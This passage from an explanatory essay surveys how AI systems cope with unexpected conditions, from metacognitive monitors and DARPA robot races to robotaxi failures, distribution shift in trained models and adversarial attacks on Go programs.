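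The group's papers differ on when the monitors hurt performance. In the 2006 paper, Anderson and colleagues reported that the simple monitor did slightly worse than ordinary Q-learning after small changes, and that the sophisticated one did at least as well in every case. Anderson and Perlis in 2005 and Haidarian and colleagues in 2010, who seem to be describing the same experiment, reported some underperformance by the sophisticated monitor after moderate changes. The 2006 paper describes the experiment in the most detail and is probably more reliable.

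The experiment is good evidence that a program can recover faster if it detects that what it learned earlier no longer applies. It is weaker evidence that this works for unforeseen changes, because the researchers set the thresholds and points knowing which kinds of change they were testing. For instance, the scoring treated changes of sign as especially serious, and several of the tests involved such changes.

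Anderson and colleagues thought that monitoring could be especially important for machines that can't keep exploring. NASA, for instance, discourages random deviations from established procedures. A machine with a monitor could follow a fixed policy and start learning only when something went wrong. Reinforcement learning, the field that includes Q-learning, doesn't seem to have made this standard practice. *Meta-Cognitive Reinforcement Learning with Self-Doubt and Recovery* (2026) still describes existing robust methods as fundamentally limited because they give learners no explicit way to assess how far to trust their own learning.

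### The tank and the trains

The group's next test was Bolo, a computer game in which players drive tanks around a map and capture refuelling bases and gun emplacements called pillboxes. Programs can also play, but human players usually beat them easily, partly by setting traps that the programmers hadn't foreseen. The Maryland program used simple STRIPS-style plans, such as finding a pillbox and driving over it to capture it. This worked until the researchers made some pillboxes "angry", meaning they had armour and fired at the tank.

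The monitor's main expectation was that the tank would survive. When the first angry pillbox destroyed the tank, the monitor compared successful and unsuccessful attempts to capture pillboxes and found that only pillboxes with intact armour had destroyed the tank. It then searched for an action that would reduce armour. In the reported case, the player had no record of one, so the monitor ranked all the available actions by how likely they were to do so and tried them until one, firing at the pillbox, worked. The player then added this action to its plan.

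This goes beyond picking a response from a list, because nobody had programmed in the fact that shooting reduces armour. But failed attempts did little harm in Bolo, since the game issues a new tank whenever the old one is destroyed. The player's sensors already reported the state of a pillbox's armour, so the monitor only had to learn that armour mattered.

The dialogue experiments used TRAINS-96, a simulation in which a person controls trains with English commands. In one test, the user asked for the Boston train to go to New York, and the system sent one of several trains in Boston. The user said no and repeated the command. The original program sent the same train again. The version with MCL detected a contradiction, because the user had rejected an action and then apparently requested it again. It inferred that it might have misidentified "the Boston train" and sent a different one.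 If there was no other train in Boston, it asked the user to specify the train by name.

A later system, ALFRED, could also deal with unfamiliar words. When a user asked it to send "the Metro" to Boston, it worked out from the command "send" that the Metro must be a train, and asked which one. It handled silence with a few simple responses. If a user didn't answer a question in time, ALFRED repeated the question. If that failed, it asked whether everything was all right, and after further silence it stopped expecting an answer.

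These examples show what the loop can do, but not how reliably, because Schmill and colleagues described particular cases in Bolo and the dialogue systems without giving success rates. The group had also built each of these monitors separately, so the trials didn't test whether one general monitor would work for any program. In 2010 Perlis described a plan to test this by using the same code to monitor ALFRED, simulated reconnaissance robots and physical robots exploring a mock-up of Mars. A year later Cox and Perlis wrote that MCL had been effective in numerous domains, but they cited work from 2005 to 2008, before Perlis described the planned test.

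### Where the expectations come from

The most serious doubt about MCL concerns its expectations. Haidarian and colleagues explained that a program's designer supplies the first expectations, and that the system can then adjust them or learn others. For the desert vehicle that got stuck at a fence, the designer needs to supply only the obvious expectation that driving should change the vehicle's position.

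Medicine is harder. A monitor attached to MYCIN might have the expectation that patients improve after treatment, but a cholera patient could die before the monitor detected a problem. An expectation about the patient's fluid balance would give an earlier warning, but whoever writes it has to know that losing fluid is dangerous and that antibiotics don't replace it. Lenat wanted to put this sort of knowledge into Cyc. Even if the Maryland group is right that a short list of responses is enough, the program may still need a large store of knowledge to determine when to use them.

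Perlis acknowledged this possibility and said what would refute his hypothesis. He divided the loop into five parts: having expectations, detecting violations, assessing what might explain them, deciding on a response, and revising the expectations. The hypothesis would be false if any of these turned out to be "AI-hard", meaning as hard as building human-level intelligence. MCL might then do everything he claimed and still not produce flexible machines, because it would only have moved the problem into that part. He believed programmers could implement all five parts, largely with existing technology.

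This condition is clear but hard to apply. If nobody managed to build a general source of expectations, the task might have been AI-hard, or researchers might just have needed more time. Lenat could also defend Cyc by saying it needed more time. Having expectations seems the most likely of the five parts to fail, since Perlis wrote that it requires ideas about how the world works.

Engineers already had a similar method, called fault detection, isolation and recovery, which detects a fault, works out which part is responsible and applies a repair. Haidarian and colleagues objected that its models and repairs tend to be specific to one machine, whereas MCL's general responses allow discoveries like the Bolo player's. But a specific model was useful on Deep Space One, where Livingstone used its model of the spacecraft to identify a thruster that seemed to be stuck, so the Remote Agent could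 steer without it. A monitor with only general categories might have concluded little more than that the craft wasn't turning as expected. But Livingstone had no model of the Remote Agent's own programs and couldn't diagnose their stall, which a general expectation of regular activity would have caught. The two methods work well together, with general responses as a fallback for faults that the specific models leave out.

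### Agents that change their goals

MCL helps a program return to its goal, or give up on it, but sometimes a surprise calls for a different goal. Suppose a ship is carrying cargo to a port and its sensors detect a lifeboat ahead. An agent that can only repair its plan will steer around the lifeboat and continue. In 2010 Matthew Molineaux, Matthew Klenk and David Aha proposed a method called goal-driven autonomy, which would let the ship's agent decide to rescue the people in the lifeboat first.

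Molineaux and colleagues built an agent called ARTUE and tested it in a simulation for naval training. ARTUE carried out its plan and compared what happened with what it expected. If it found a discrepancy, it looked for an explanation, such as that another ship had sunk. It then used the explanation to form a new goal if one was needed, and decided which of its goals to pursue. The researchers reported that ARTUE performed well and that each component contributed to the result. ARTUE formed its goals from rules that people had written for the simulation, each with an urgency rating, so it could respond to an unexpected lifeboat only if somebody had written a rule that covered rescues.

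Cox and Perlis were meanwhile developing the metacognitive integrated dual-cycle architecture, or MIDCA, which applies the loop at two levels. One cycle perceives the world, interprets it, chooses goals, plans and acts. The other monitors the first cycle's reasoning and can change its goals or methods. In one demonstration, an agent built houses out of blocks, and some caught fire. MIDCA could explain the fires as the work of an arsonist and adopt the goal of catching the culprit, which would prevent further fires, while an agent that only reacted to each fire would have to keep putting them out.

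In later work on MIDCA, an agent building towers ran short of mortar and changed its goal from sturdy towers to ordinary ones, which it could build without mortar. This is a small example of strategic perspective, because the agent kept the most important part of its aim and gave up a less important part. However, its designers had already specified that an ordinary tower was an acceptable substitute. A robot that finds the pharmacy shut would similarly need to be told, or work out, that calling the doctor would serve the patient just as well.

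## Robots and driverless cars outside the laboratory, 2004–2026

Most of the Maryland group's programs ran in simulations, where the researchers chose the surprises, but machines that work outdoors face events that nobody planned. DARPA's vehicle races tested whether vehicles could handle such events on courses that the teams had never driven, and driverless taxis have since had to handle them on public streets.

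### From seven miles to 132

In 2004 DARPA offered $1 million for the fastest vehicle to cross 142 miles of the Mojave Desert in under ten hours without human help. None got further than 7.4 miles. One vehicle got stuck at a fence, but DARPA also listed some that stopped with little in their way. The Golem Group's vehicle stopped on a steep hill with its engine running because it wasn't applying enough throttle to climb. Another left the route after three-quarters of a mile and stood still for 90 minutes while its sensors searched for the route. A check on forward progress would have detected both failures.

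DARPA repeated the race in October 2005, and in 2007 it held the Urban Challenge, which added traffic.

| Contest | Course | Vehicles in the final | Finishers | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grand Challenge, 2004 | 142 miles of desert | 15, of which two withdrew before the start | 0 | 7.4 miles |
| Grand Challenge, 2005 | 132 miles of desert | 23 | 5 | Stanford's Stanley, in just under 6 hours 54 minutes |
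| Urban Challenge, 2007 | 60 miles of streets on a former air base | 11 | 6 | Carnegie Mellon's Boss, in first place |

All but one of the vehicles in DARPA's 2005 desert race went farther than the best vehicle of 2004. In its report to Congress, DARPA (2006) described the contest as largely a software race, since every vehicle was mechanically capable of finishing. The winning team had taken the same view from the start. In *Stanley*, Thrun, Montemerlo and colleagues (2006) wrote that they had a complete, if crude, system driving in the desert almost a year before the race. They measured progress by the average distance between failures that forced a human driver to step in, which rose from about one mile in December 2004 to 20 miles in July 2005. The vehicle drove the last 418 miles before the qualifying rounds without such a failure.

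Many of the early failures were false alarms. Stanley's lasers scanned the ground ahead, and its software marked a patch as an obstacle if two nearby points differed too much in height, for example by 15 cm. But an error of less than half a degree in the car's estimate of its own tilt could make flat road look like a wall and force the car off the road. This simple test wrongly marked 12.6 per cent of drivable ground as an obstacle.

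The team noticed that the error grew with the time between the two laser readings, so they made the test allow for that time. To tune the test, a person drove the car over clear ground. The software treated everything under the wheels as drivable and a strip on either side as obstacles, then adjusted its settings to match. These labels were rough, since the strips contained plenty of harmless flat ground, but they were good enough. False alarms fell to 0.002 per cent, while the share of off-road ground that the software marked as obstacles hardly changed.

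The lasers could detect obstacles only about 22 metres ahead, which was too short for speeds above 25 mph. A camera extended the range to about 70 metres by detecting ground of the same colour as the patch the lasers had just found to be clear. It could adapt from pavement to grass in less than a second. Colour is an unreliable guide, so the team let the camera affect only the car's speed, since a steering mistake might have ended the race. If the camera found no clear corridor within 40 metres, the car slowed to 25 mph and relied on the lasers, so a camera mistake lost only a little time.

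Stanley still ran into problems nobody had planned for. Its laser data stalled 17 times, which put phantom obstacles in its map and caused four sharp swerves. In one, it drove onto the roadside bank, which happened to be drivable.

The race also left out much of what makes driving hard. Two hours before the start, DARPA gave each team a file of 2,935 points along the route, with the route's width and a speed limit at each, so Stanley didn't have to plan its own route. Officials paused slower vehicles so that faster ones could pass them while they were stationary. Thrun and colleagues acknowledged that Stanley couldn't drive in traffic or tell tall grass from rocks. The improvement between the two races is good evidence that testing and learning can make a machine reliable in one kind of terrain, but much weaker evidence that it can improvise, because DARPA supplied the overall plan and kept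 the course free of moving obstacles.

### Getting unstuck in traffic

In the Urban Challenge, the cars had to obey California's traffic rules among human-driven cars and one another, and work out their own routes between checkpoints. In *Autonomous Driving in Traffic* (2009), Urmson, Baker and colleagues, who designed Boss, attributed much of the car's success to its handling of abnormal situations and faults in its own software. One part of the software contained the rules of the road and conditions for breaking them.

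Boss's recovery system, described in more detail in *Autonomous Driving in Urban Environments* (Urmson et al.), is one of the clearest cases of muddling through in a working robot. If the car couldn't reach its next local goal, or made too little progress towards it, the program chose a different goal and raised a counter. Higher counts allowed riskier manoeuvres further from the original path, so the car tried milder remedies first and didn't keep repeating the same attempt. After several minutes with hardly any movement, another routine moved the car a short distance in a partly random direction, much as the Maryland group later recommended for the vehicle at the fence. Boss kept its list of checkpoints throughout, so it could resume its mission once it was free.

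MIT's car, Talos, had a similar series of responses to a lack of progress. After ten seconds behind a stationary vehicle, for instance, overtaking became an option. Stationary objects sometimes seemed to move as the car's viewpoint changed, so the team set the software to report movement only above 3 metres a second, a brisk jog. *The MIT–Cornell Collision and Why It Happened* (Fletcher, Teller and colleagues, 2008) describes how a German team's car crept towards Talos below that speed. Talos's software therefore treated it as a fixed obstacle and kept planning paths around it until the two cars touched.

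The paper lists two collisions and five close calls between robot cars in about six hours, all at low speed. A DARPA driver followed each car and could pause it by radio. Officials once paused a car in a lane that a second car was already entering, and another pause prevented a crash. The contest therefore tested the cars together with attentive people, who kept small misjudgements from becoming serious.

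### Robots that fell over

DARPA explicitly included human help in its next contest, the Robotics Challenge, which it began after the 2011 nuclear accident at Fukushima. In the finals, held in California in June 2015, 23 teams sent robots through a mock disaster site. Each had an hour to complete eight tasks, which included driving a small vehicle, opening a door, turning a valve, cutting a hole in a wall and climbing stairs. Three teams completed all eight. The winner, from the Korean institute KAIST, took under 45 minutes.

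Operators worked out of sight of the robots. They typically picked out a handle or valve in the sensor data, adjusted a motion that the software proposed and told the robot to carry it out. To encourage autonomy, DARPA interrupted the main data link for up to 30 seconds at a time while a robot was indoors. The robots could finish a movement during these gaps, but people still made most decisions about what to do next.

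Many robots fell, some while opening a door or stepping out of the vehicle. Carnegie Mellon's CHIMP got up again by itself, which almost none of the others could do. KAIST's robot avoided much of the risk by kneeling and rolling on wheels built into its legs. Human operators contributed common sense, but their mistakes were another disturbance that the robots had to cope with. Members of several teams, led by Christopher Atkeson of Carnegie Mellon, later reviewed the failures and attributed many of them to these mistakes. They also wanted robots to detect errors earlier, since a robot that detects a slipping foot or a missed grip may still have time to stop.

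### Three protections in a driverless taxi

A driverless taxi company can't have a supervisor follow every vehicle in another car, so it relies on three other protections. One is an operating domain, the set of roads, speeds, weather and other conditions the car is designed for. A service might cover one city and stop in heavy snow. The car has to detect for itself when it is leaving its domain, whereas MYCIN left this to the doctor.

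The car also needs a fallback for faults and for conditions outside the domain. The fallback aims to bring the car to what engineers call a minimal risk condition, usually a stop at the roadside or, if that isn't possible, in the lane. Like a spacecraft entering safe mode, the car can stop without diagnosing the problem. However, a stationary car can block an ambulance or sit on a railway crossing, so how safe the stop is depends on where it happens.

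Remote assistance is for when the car could continue but its software can't reliably work out how. The car sends a question with its camera images, and a person answers it or suggests a path. The software still steers and brakes, so a slow connection is less dangerous than with remote driving. On test cars, a person in the driver's seat usually replaces the remote staff and part of the fallback. Each of these protections has failed in ways its designers didn't expect.

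### Tempe: a label that kept changing

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the car's sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software classified her as a vehicle, then as "other", and switched between the two several times. It then classified her as a bicycle before changing the classification again.

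Whenever an object's label changed, the software discarded the record of its earlier movement, which it used to help predict the object's path. It treated anything labelled "other" as stationary. Even the right label might not have been enough, because Uber hadn't programmed the system to recognise and react to jaywalkers, as Fortune (2019) reported from the investigators' documents. So the car had tracked something for several seconds without predicting that it would cross the lane.

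The software determined 1.2 seconds before impact that a collision was imminent and that the car could no longer steer around Herzberg. It then waited one second, a delay Uber had added because the system often raised false alarms. The delay was meant to give the software time to check the hazard or the operator time to take over. The car sounded a warning 0.2 seconds before impact and hit her at 39 mph.

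A rough calculation shows how much the lost time mattered. At 43 mph, or 19.2 metres a second, a car that brakes at 7 metres per second squared stops in

19.2² / (2 × 7) ≈ 26 metres.

The sensors first detected Herzberg when she was about 108 metres away, four times the distance the car needed to stop. At 1.2 seconds before impact, she was about 23 metres away. Full braking at that moment would have reduced the impact speed to roughly 15 mph, ignoring the short delay before the brakes took effect.

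The NTSB found that the probable cause of the crash was the operator's failure to watch the road while she looked at her phone. It also criticised Uber's safety management and lack of operator supervision. Volvo had fitted the car with its own automatic emergency braking, but Uber switched this off when the computer was driving. Streetsblog USA's *How Uber's Self-Driving System Failed to Brake and Avoid Killing Elaine Herzberg* (2018) quotes the board's preliminary finding that Uber had also disabled emergency braking by its own system. This left the operator as the only backup, in the monotonous supervisory role that Bainbridge had warned about in 1983.

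The software could have treated the repeated relabelling as an anomaly. A real object doesn't turn from a car into a bicycle, so rapid changes suggest that the classification is unreliable, and the vehicle could have slowed down without working out what the object was. But labels also flicker for harmless reasons, and a vehicle that brakes every time may get hit from behind. Slowing gently when in doubt, as Stanley did, does less harm than an emergency stop if the alarm is false.

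### San Francisco: the stop that wasn't the end

On 2 October 2023, a car driven by a human in San Francisco hit a woman and threw her in front of a driverless car belonging to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car braked, hit her and stopped. According to Fortune (2024), it then misclassified the accident as a side-on collision and began to pull over with the woman pinned underneath. It dragged her about 20 feet. She survived with severe injuries.

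Exponent, an engineering firm commissioned by Cruise, traced the decision to several errors. The software failed to locate the woman, misjudged which part of the car had struck her and was wrong about the car's own position, according to the summary in Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet*. Her lower legs had stayed in view of one side camera, but the software did not keep track of her.

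Pulling over after a minor side impact is sensible because it clears the lane, but here that fallback caused the harm. The software had a rule for what to do after a collision but too little understanding of why a car should move at all, and it lacked the expectation that a person the car had just hit must be nearby. A human driver who hit a pedestrian and then lost sight of them would probably get out and look. The car could have stayed where it was, even though it couldn't look underneath itself.

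Exponent's findings formed part of a report by the law firm Quinn Emanuel. Smith (2024), a legal scholar who studies automated driving, pointed out that the firm's clients included both Cruise and General Motors, and that the report left out General Motors' internal discussions. This is a reason for caution about the report's account of who knew what afterwards, when Cruise failed to point out the dragging to regulators. There is less reason to doubt its account of the software, because that account embarrassed the company. Cruise halted its service, and General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis in December 2024.

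### San Francisco: too many questions at once

On 20 December 2025, a power cut darkened traffic lights across San Francisco. At its height, 130,000 customers had no electricity, according to Bloomberg Government's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025). Videos showed cars from Waymo, which is owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, standing in the middle of streets with their hazard lights flashing.

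The cars had a rule to treat dark traffic signals as four-way stops. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars passed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. Sometimes, however, a car requested confirmation from a remote assistant that it was safe to go. With so many signals out at once, these requests backed up, and the waiting cars added to the congestion. Waymo eventually directed the fleet to pull over and park, then returned the cars to their depots in waves.

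Waymo's explanation is plausible, but it is the company's own account and omits how many cars stopped and how long they waited. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) also reported that the power cut had knocked out mobile networks, which the cars need to reach the assistants. The total of 7,000 is also not enough to judge how well the fleet coped without the number of failed attempts.

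Waymo's confirmation process dated from its early deployment, IoT Insider reported. It was a reasonable precaution while the fleet was small and dark traffic signals were rare. Each car's request was reasonable, but together the requests overwhelmed the staff. A commentary from Stanford CIS, a law-school centre on technology policy, noted that some robotaxis were blocking others, so clearing a jam might require moving particular cars first. An assistant who deals with each car separately can't easily work out that order.

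Waymo responded with a software update that gives its cars more information about regional power cuts, so that they can act more decisively. This should help in the next blackout, but it is less clear whether it would help in an earthquake, when roads may be damaged as well as signals dark. Philip Koopman, a specialist in autonomous vehicles at Carnegie Mellon, argued in Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) that regulators should demand proof that the cars would handle an earthquake too.

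| Case | Built-in expectation | What the system registered | Response that failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uber, 2018 | People don't cross away from crosswalks, and "other" objects stay still | An object whose label kept changing | The software delayed braking and the operator wasn't watching |
| Cruise, 2023 | After a side impact, a car should clear the lane | A side impact | The car pulled over with a person beneath it |
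| Waymo, 2025 | An assistant will answer a request promptly | Dark signals and slow answers | Cars waited where they were |

Uber's and Cruise's systems had misinterpreted the situation. Waymo's cars had mostly interpreted theirs correctly and requested help, a suitable general strategy that failed because too many cars used it at once.

### The safety record

Three memorable failures don't show how driverless cars compare with human drivers, who killed about 40,000 people a year on American roads in this period. The best evidence concerns Waymo, which has driven by far the most miles in the United States without anyone at the wheel. In a peer-reviewed study published in 2025, the company's researchers compared its crashes over 56.7 million such miles with an estimate of how many human drivers would have had over the same distance on similar streets in the same cities. Waymo's cars had 85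 per cent fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries, and 92 per cent fewer that injured pedestrians. The company later reported about 90 per cent fewer serious-injury crashes over 127 million miles.

The insurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, reached a similar result by comparing liability claims over 25.3 million miles. Waymo had two bodily injury claims, compared with about 26 expected for human drivers based on Swiss Re's figures. Claims depend less on what a company chooses to report, but people can file them months after a crash, and both of the claims against Waymo were still open when the study appeared.

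Waymo took part in both comparisons and chooses where its cars drive, and the human average includes drunk drivers and old cars. These factors are unlikely to explain all of the differences, which are very large, and the researchers tried to match the streets. The evidence on deaths is weaker because they are rare. American drivers have roughly 1.2 fatal accidents or deaths per 100 million miles, depending on how one counts. To show with 95 per cent confidence that it was safer than that, a fleet would have to drive about 250 million miles without a death. A fleet only as safe as human drivers would have a chance of e^(−1.2 × 2.5), or about 5 per cent, of doing so by luck.

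In February 2026, Waymo reported more than 400,000 rides a week in six American metropolitan areas. The added miles make the crash statistics more reliable, but a larger fleet also means that more cars running the same software can fail at the same time. Human drivers make more mistakes on an ordinary day, but they rarely all make the same one at once. The crash statistics don't count blocked streets, so the blackout hardly affects them, even though a blocked fire engine would matter a great deal.

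### Does asking for help count?

Asking for help was one of the Maryland group's all-purpose responses. A car that stops and requests help has at least detected that it may be near its limits. It also determines when to make the request and continues to drive itself after the answer. By this standard, the remote assistant is a resource for the car, as a stranger giving directions is for a human driver.

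The comparison is weaker when the assistant supplies judgement the car lacks. If a person has to recognise what is happening and draw a path around it, the car has noted the anomaly, but the person has assessed it and chosen the response. An assistant who only confirms the car's decision contributes much less. Companies seldom publish how many requests are of each kind, so outsiders can't easily judge how much the car improvises on its own.

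Waymo told a US senator in February 2026 that about 70 assistants were on duty at any time for roughly 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. That is clearly too few to be driving the cars, and a ratio that works on ordinary days leaves little margin in an emergency. Suppose each request takes 30 seconds, so one assistant can handle two a minute. If each of the 43 cars needs help once an hour, the assistant is idle more than half the time. If a blackout makes each car need help after every ten minutes of driving, 20 moving cars are enough to produce two requests a minute, the most the assistant can handle. At least 23 of the 43 cars will then be stopped at any moment, and adding cars only makes the queue longer.

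A fairer test of the car's own ability is therefore what it does when nobody answers. People who get no reply usually try something else. A Waymo car at a dark junction could stop waiting, as the dialogue system ALFRED did, and treat the junction as a four-way stop, which it can already do. The Cruise car should have stayed put however long an answer took. A time limit alone isn't enough, because the right response to silence depends on whom the car might hurt by moving or by staying.

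## Trained models under changed conditions, 2012–2026

Driverless cars mostly recognise pedestrians and cyclists with neural networks. A training program adjusts millions of numerical connections in the network until its outputs fit a large set of labelled examples, so nobody has to write a rule for what a bicycle looks like. In 2012 a network called AlexNet won the annual ImageNet photo-recognition contest by a wide margin, and within a few years trained models had replaced hand-written rules in much of AI. Programmers no longer had to think of every exception, but they now depended on training examples, which can also omit cases.

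### The case against built-in knowledge

The best-known argument for this change is Richard Sutton's two-page essay *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). He argues that general methods that exploit growing computing power have always eventually beaten methods that rely on human knowledge. Computing keeps getting cheaper, but a single research project is too short to benefit much, so researchers get quicker results by building in what they know about a subject. Those gains level off, and the built-in knowledge may hinder methods that could use far more computing.

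Sutton gave four examples. The program that beat the world chess champion in 1997 relied on massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to capture how people understand chess. Go followed about twenty years later, when programs combined search with learning from games they played against themselves. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat programs built on knowledge of words and the human vocal tract. In vision, trained networks replaced programs that looked for edges and simple solid shapes. He concluded that the contents of minds are too complex to write down, so people should build in only methods for discovering them, chiefly search and learning.

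Sutton's view is nearly the opposite of Lenat's plan for Cyc, and forty years of work on Cyc support it. But his examples are all tasks in which success is easy to measure and the aim stays fixed. They are good evidence that learning achieves higher scores on such tasks, but much weaker evidence that a trained system copes when conditions change, which the essay doesn't discuss. Researchers also kept building knowledge into their systems. Modern vision networks, as Sutton noted, use convolution, which applies the same pattern detector at every position in an image because its designers knew that a cat is still a cat in the corner of a photograph.

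### How a model learns the wrong cue

A distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it receives in use. Standard tests tend to hide how poorly a model handles such a shift, because developers usually split one dataset at random into training and test sets, so both share its peculiarities. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) uses the word shortcut for a decision rule that does well on such a test but fails on data that differ systematically from the test data.

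One model detected pneumonia in X-rays from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new hospitals. It had learned to recognise which hospital a scan came from, for instance from a metal token visible in the scan, and some hospitals had more pneumonia patients than others.

An invented example shows how this happens. Suppose that half the patients in a collection are ill, that a hospital's token matches the diagnosis 95 per cent of the time and a shadow on the lung 80 per cent, and that the two cues go wrong independently. A model that uses only the token is right 95 per cent of the time. The token is right and the shadow wrong in 0.95 × 0.2 = 19 per cent of cases, and the reverse happens in only 0.05 × 0.8 = 4 per cent. Even with both cues available, the best rule for this collection therefore follows the token every time, and the shadow affects only how confident the model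 is.

At a new hospital, the token matches the diagnosis only half the time, while the shadow is as reliable as before.

| | Share of cases in training | Model's confidence | Share of cases in use | Accuracy in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cues agree | 77% | 98.7% | 50% | 80% |
| Cues disagree | 23% | 82.6% | 50% | 20% |

Overall accuracy drops from 95 to 50 per cent, which is no better than chance. A model that used only the shadow would have scored 80 per cent at both hospitals, but its developers would have rejected it because it scored lower on the test.

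Training worked correctly in this example, because it found the best rule for the data. Geirhos and colleagues showed the same thing with a small network trained to tell stars from moons. In the training images, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons in the other two corners. The network learned the positions, and its accuracy fell to chance when the shapes appeared in different places. Its designers wanted it to use shape, but nothing in the training images indicated this.

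Larger training sets don't automatically remove shortcuts. Most photographs of cows include grass, however many one collects, and networks have failed to recognise a cow on a beach. Examples that break the link help, such as cows on beaches or X-rays from many hospitals, but somebody has to suspect the link or collect the right examples by luck. Learning has therefore moved the source of brittleness from rules that experts leave out to coincidences in the training data. These coincidences are harder to find, because a programmer can read MYCIN's rules but can't read a network's connections in the same way.

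The table also suggests a remedy of the kind the Maryland group recommended. The cues agreed in 77 per cent of the training cases but only 50 per cent of the new ones, so a monitor that tracked the rate of agreement could detect the change within a few dozen scans, before anybody had confirmed a diagnosis. It would need access to the two cues separately, though, and an ordinary network doesn't provide a list of the cues it uses.

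### The same test with new photographs

Even a very slight change in conditions can make a model considerably less accurate. ImageNet contains photographs in 1,000 categories, and by 2019 researchers had been competing on the same test images for almost a decade. For *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues built a new test set, following the original procedure as closely as they could. They collected photographs uploaded to the same website in a similar period and paid online workers to check them under the original instructions. They then tested existing models on 10,000 of the new images.

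Every model did worse, typically by 11 to 14 percentage points. The best one fell from 82.9 to 72.2 per cent, and AlexNet from 56.5 to 44.0. Bad luck in the choice of images could explain only about one point. An obvious suspicion was that developers had spent years tuning their models to the old test. In that case the newest models, which had benefited most from the tuning, should have lost the most. But the models finished in almost the same order, and their scores followed a straight line:

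new accuracy ≈ 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2

Each ten-point gain on the old test came with a gain of about eleven points on the new one, so the progress was real. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were slightly harder. When they used only the easiest of their candidate photographs, scores returned almost exactly to their old levels.

This failure is less dramatic than failing to recognize a cow on a beach, since harder pictures should lower anyone's score. It matters because the researchers were trying to change nothing. If accuracy falls eleven points on a careful reconstruction of the test, a published accuracy is a poor guide to how a model will perform with a different camera in another country.

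By 2026 the leading image models were trained on huge numbers of pictures paired with text from the web. *Text Is Just Another Shot in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports an average of 82.8 per cent on four shifted versions of the ImageNet test, which include sketches and other artistic renditions. The best earlier result it lists for methods based on CLIP, an older model of this type, was 61.6 per cent. It is unclear how much of this large improvement comes from coping with unfamiliar images, because the web is full of sketches and they may be fairly familiar to a model trained on it. *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026), a survey of such models, warns that they may do much worse on medical images, charts, screenshots or photographs taken in unusual light. Wider training has extended the range of images the models can handle, but it is still hard to detect when an image falls outside that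 range.

### Altered games

Photographs test only recognition, but an agent that acts can also fail by learning which moves work without learning why. Kansky, Silver and colleagues (2017), in *Schema Networks*, tested this with Breakout, a video game in which the player moves a paddle to bounce a ball against rows of bricks. They trained a learner called A3C on the standard game, then had it play altered versions without further training, whereas the Maryland group's grid learners could relearn after a change of rewards.

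For comparison, Kansky and colleagues tested their own system, the Schema Network, which learned small rules of cause and effect, such as how the ball moves after it touches the paddle. It chose actions by working backwards from a reward to the moves that would produce it, much as older planners worked backwards from a goal. Moving the paddle doesn't change those rules, so the system only had to make a different plan.

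| Change to the game | A3C | A3C given object information | Schema Network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paddle a few pixels higher | 0.6 | 11.1 | 41.4 |
| Wall in the middle of the screen | 9.6 | 8.0 | 35.2 |
| Bricks that reappear elsewhere when hit | 6.8 | 6.9 | 21.4 |
| Three balls to juggle, no bricks | −39.4 | −17.5 | −0.1 |

The average scores per game clearly favour the Schema Network, even though those for A3C use only its best two training runs out of five. But Kansky and colleagues gave no score for A3C on the standard game, so readers can't tell how much the changes lowered its score. A3C had trained on only 200,000 frames, very few for a method of this kind, and may not have played the standard game well either. The Schema Network also had an easier task than a robot would, because it received a list of the objects on the screen and the game involved no chance. All the researchers worked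 for Vicarious, which developed the Schema Network.

Later work used a wider range of games. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (2025) describes agents trained on original Atari games and tested on altered ones. Most of the alterations made a game simpler, and others, such as a change of colour, shouldn't have mattered. An agent that had learned the intended task would have done at least as well as before. People also played some of the altered games, and the agents compared poorly with them. In 2025 this weakness was still common in agents trained on a single game.

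### Losing at Go to a weak player

Go is a fair test of whether brittleness disappears once a program is good enough, because the rules never change and the best programs are far stronger than any human. Two players take turns placing stones, and a player captures an opposing group by occupying all the empty points next to it.

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained opponents to beat KataGo, the strongest Go program available to the public. Each opponent learned by playing against a fixed copy of KataGo. The first caused KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the opponent was ahead on points. Training this opponent took 0.13 per cent of the computing used to train KataGo, and it won 99.9 per cent of games when KataGo played without searching ahead. The researchers blocked this trick with a hand-written rule and trained another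 opponent.

The new opponent exploited a more serious weakness by luring KataGo into forming a ring of connected stones, then surrounding the ring and capturing all of it. It won more than 97 per cent of games when KataGo played at superhuman strength, and 72 per cent when KataGo examined ten million positions before each move. Yet the opponent lost to human amateurs. Human experts learned the method and, without a computer's help, used it to beat several leading programs.

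Programmers can often fix a known weakness by adding examples of it to the training data, and KataGo's developer did so. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested this defence and two others in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*. KataGo learned to beat the original attacker, but a newly trained one won 56 per cent of games against the May 2024 version, which searched 65,536 positions per move. Tseng and colleagues then ran nine rounds in which the program and its attacker were trained in turn. The last attacker still won 42 per cent of games when the program searched the same number of positions. They also trained a program that used a vision transformer instead of a convolutional network, to test whether convolution caused the weakness. According to *Vision transformer*, a page on the project's website, the new program remained vulnerable to the original ring attack.

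The defences had some effect. One further attacker beat the program from the nine rounds in 81 per cent of games when the program searched 512 positions per move, but *Iterated adversarial training*, another page on the site, reports a success rate of only 4 per cent when the program searched 4,096. However, the program learned to resist only particular shapes. A beginner who has been told about the ring can recognise a larger or longer one, whereas the program needed new examples for each. Tseng and colleagues suspected that self-play training was responsible, because a program that meets only copies of itself may never see the positions it misjudges.

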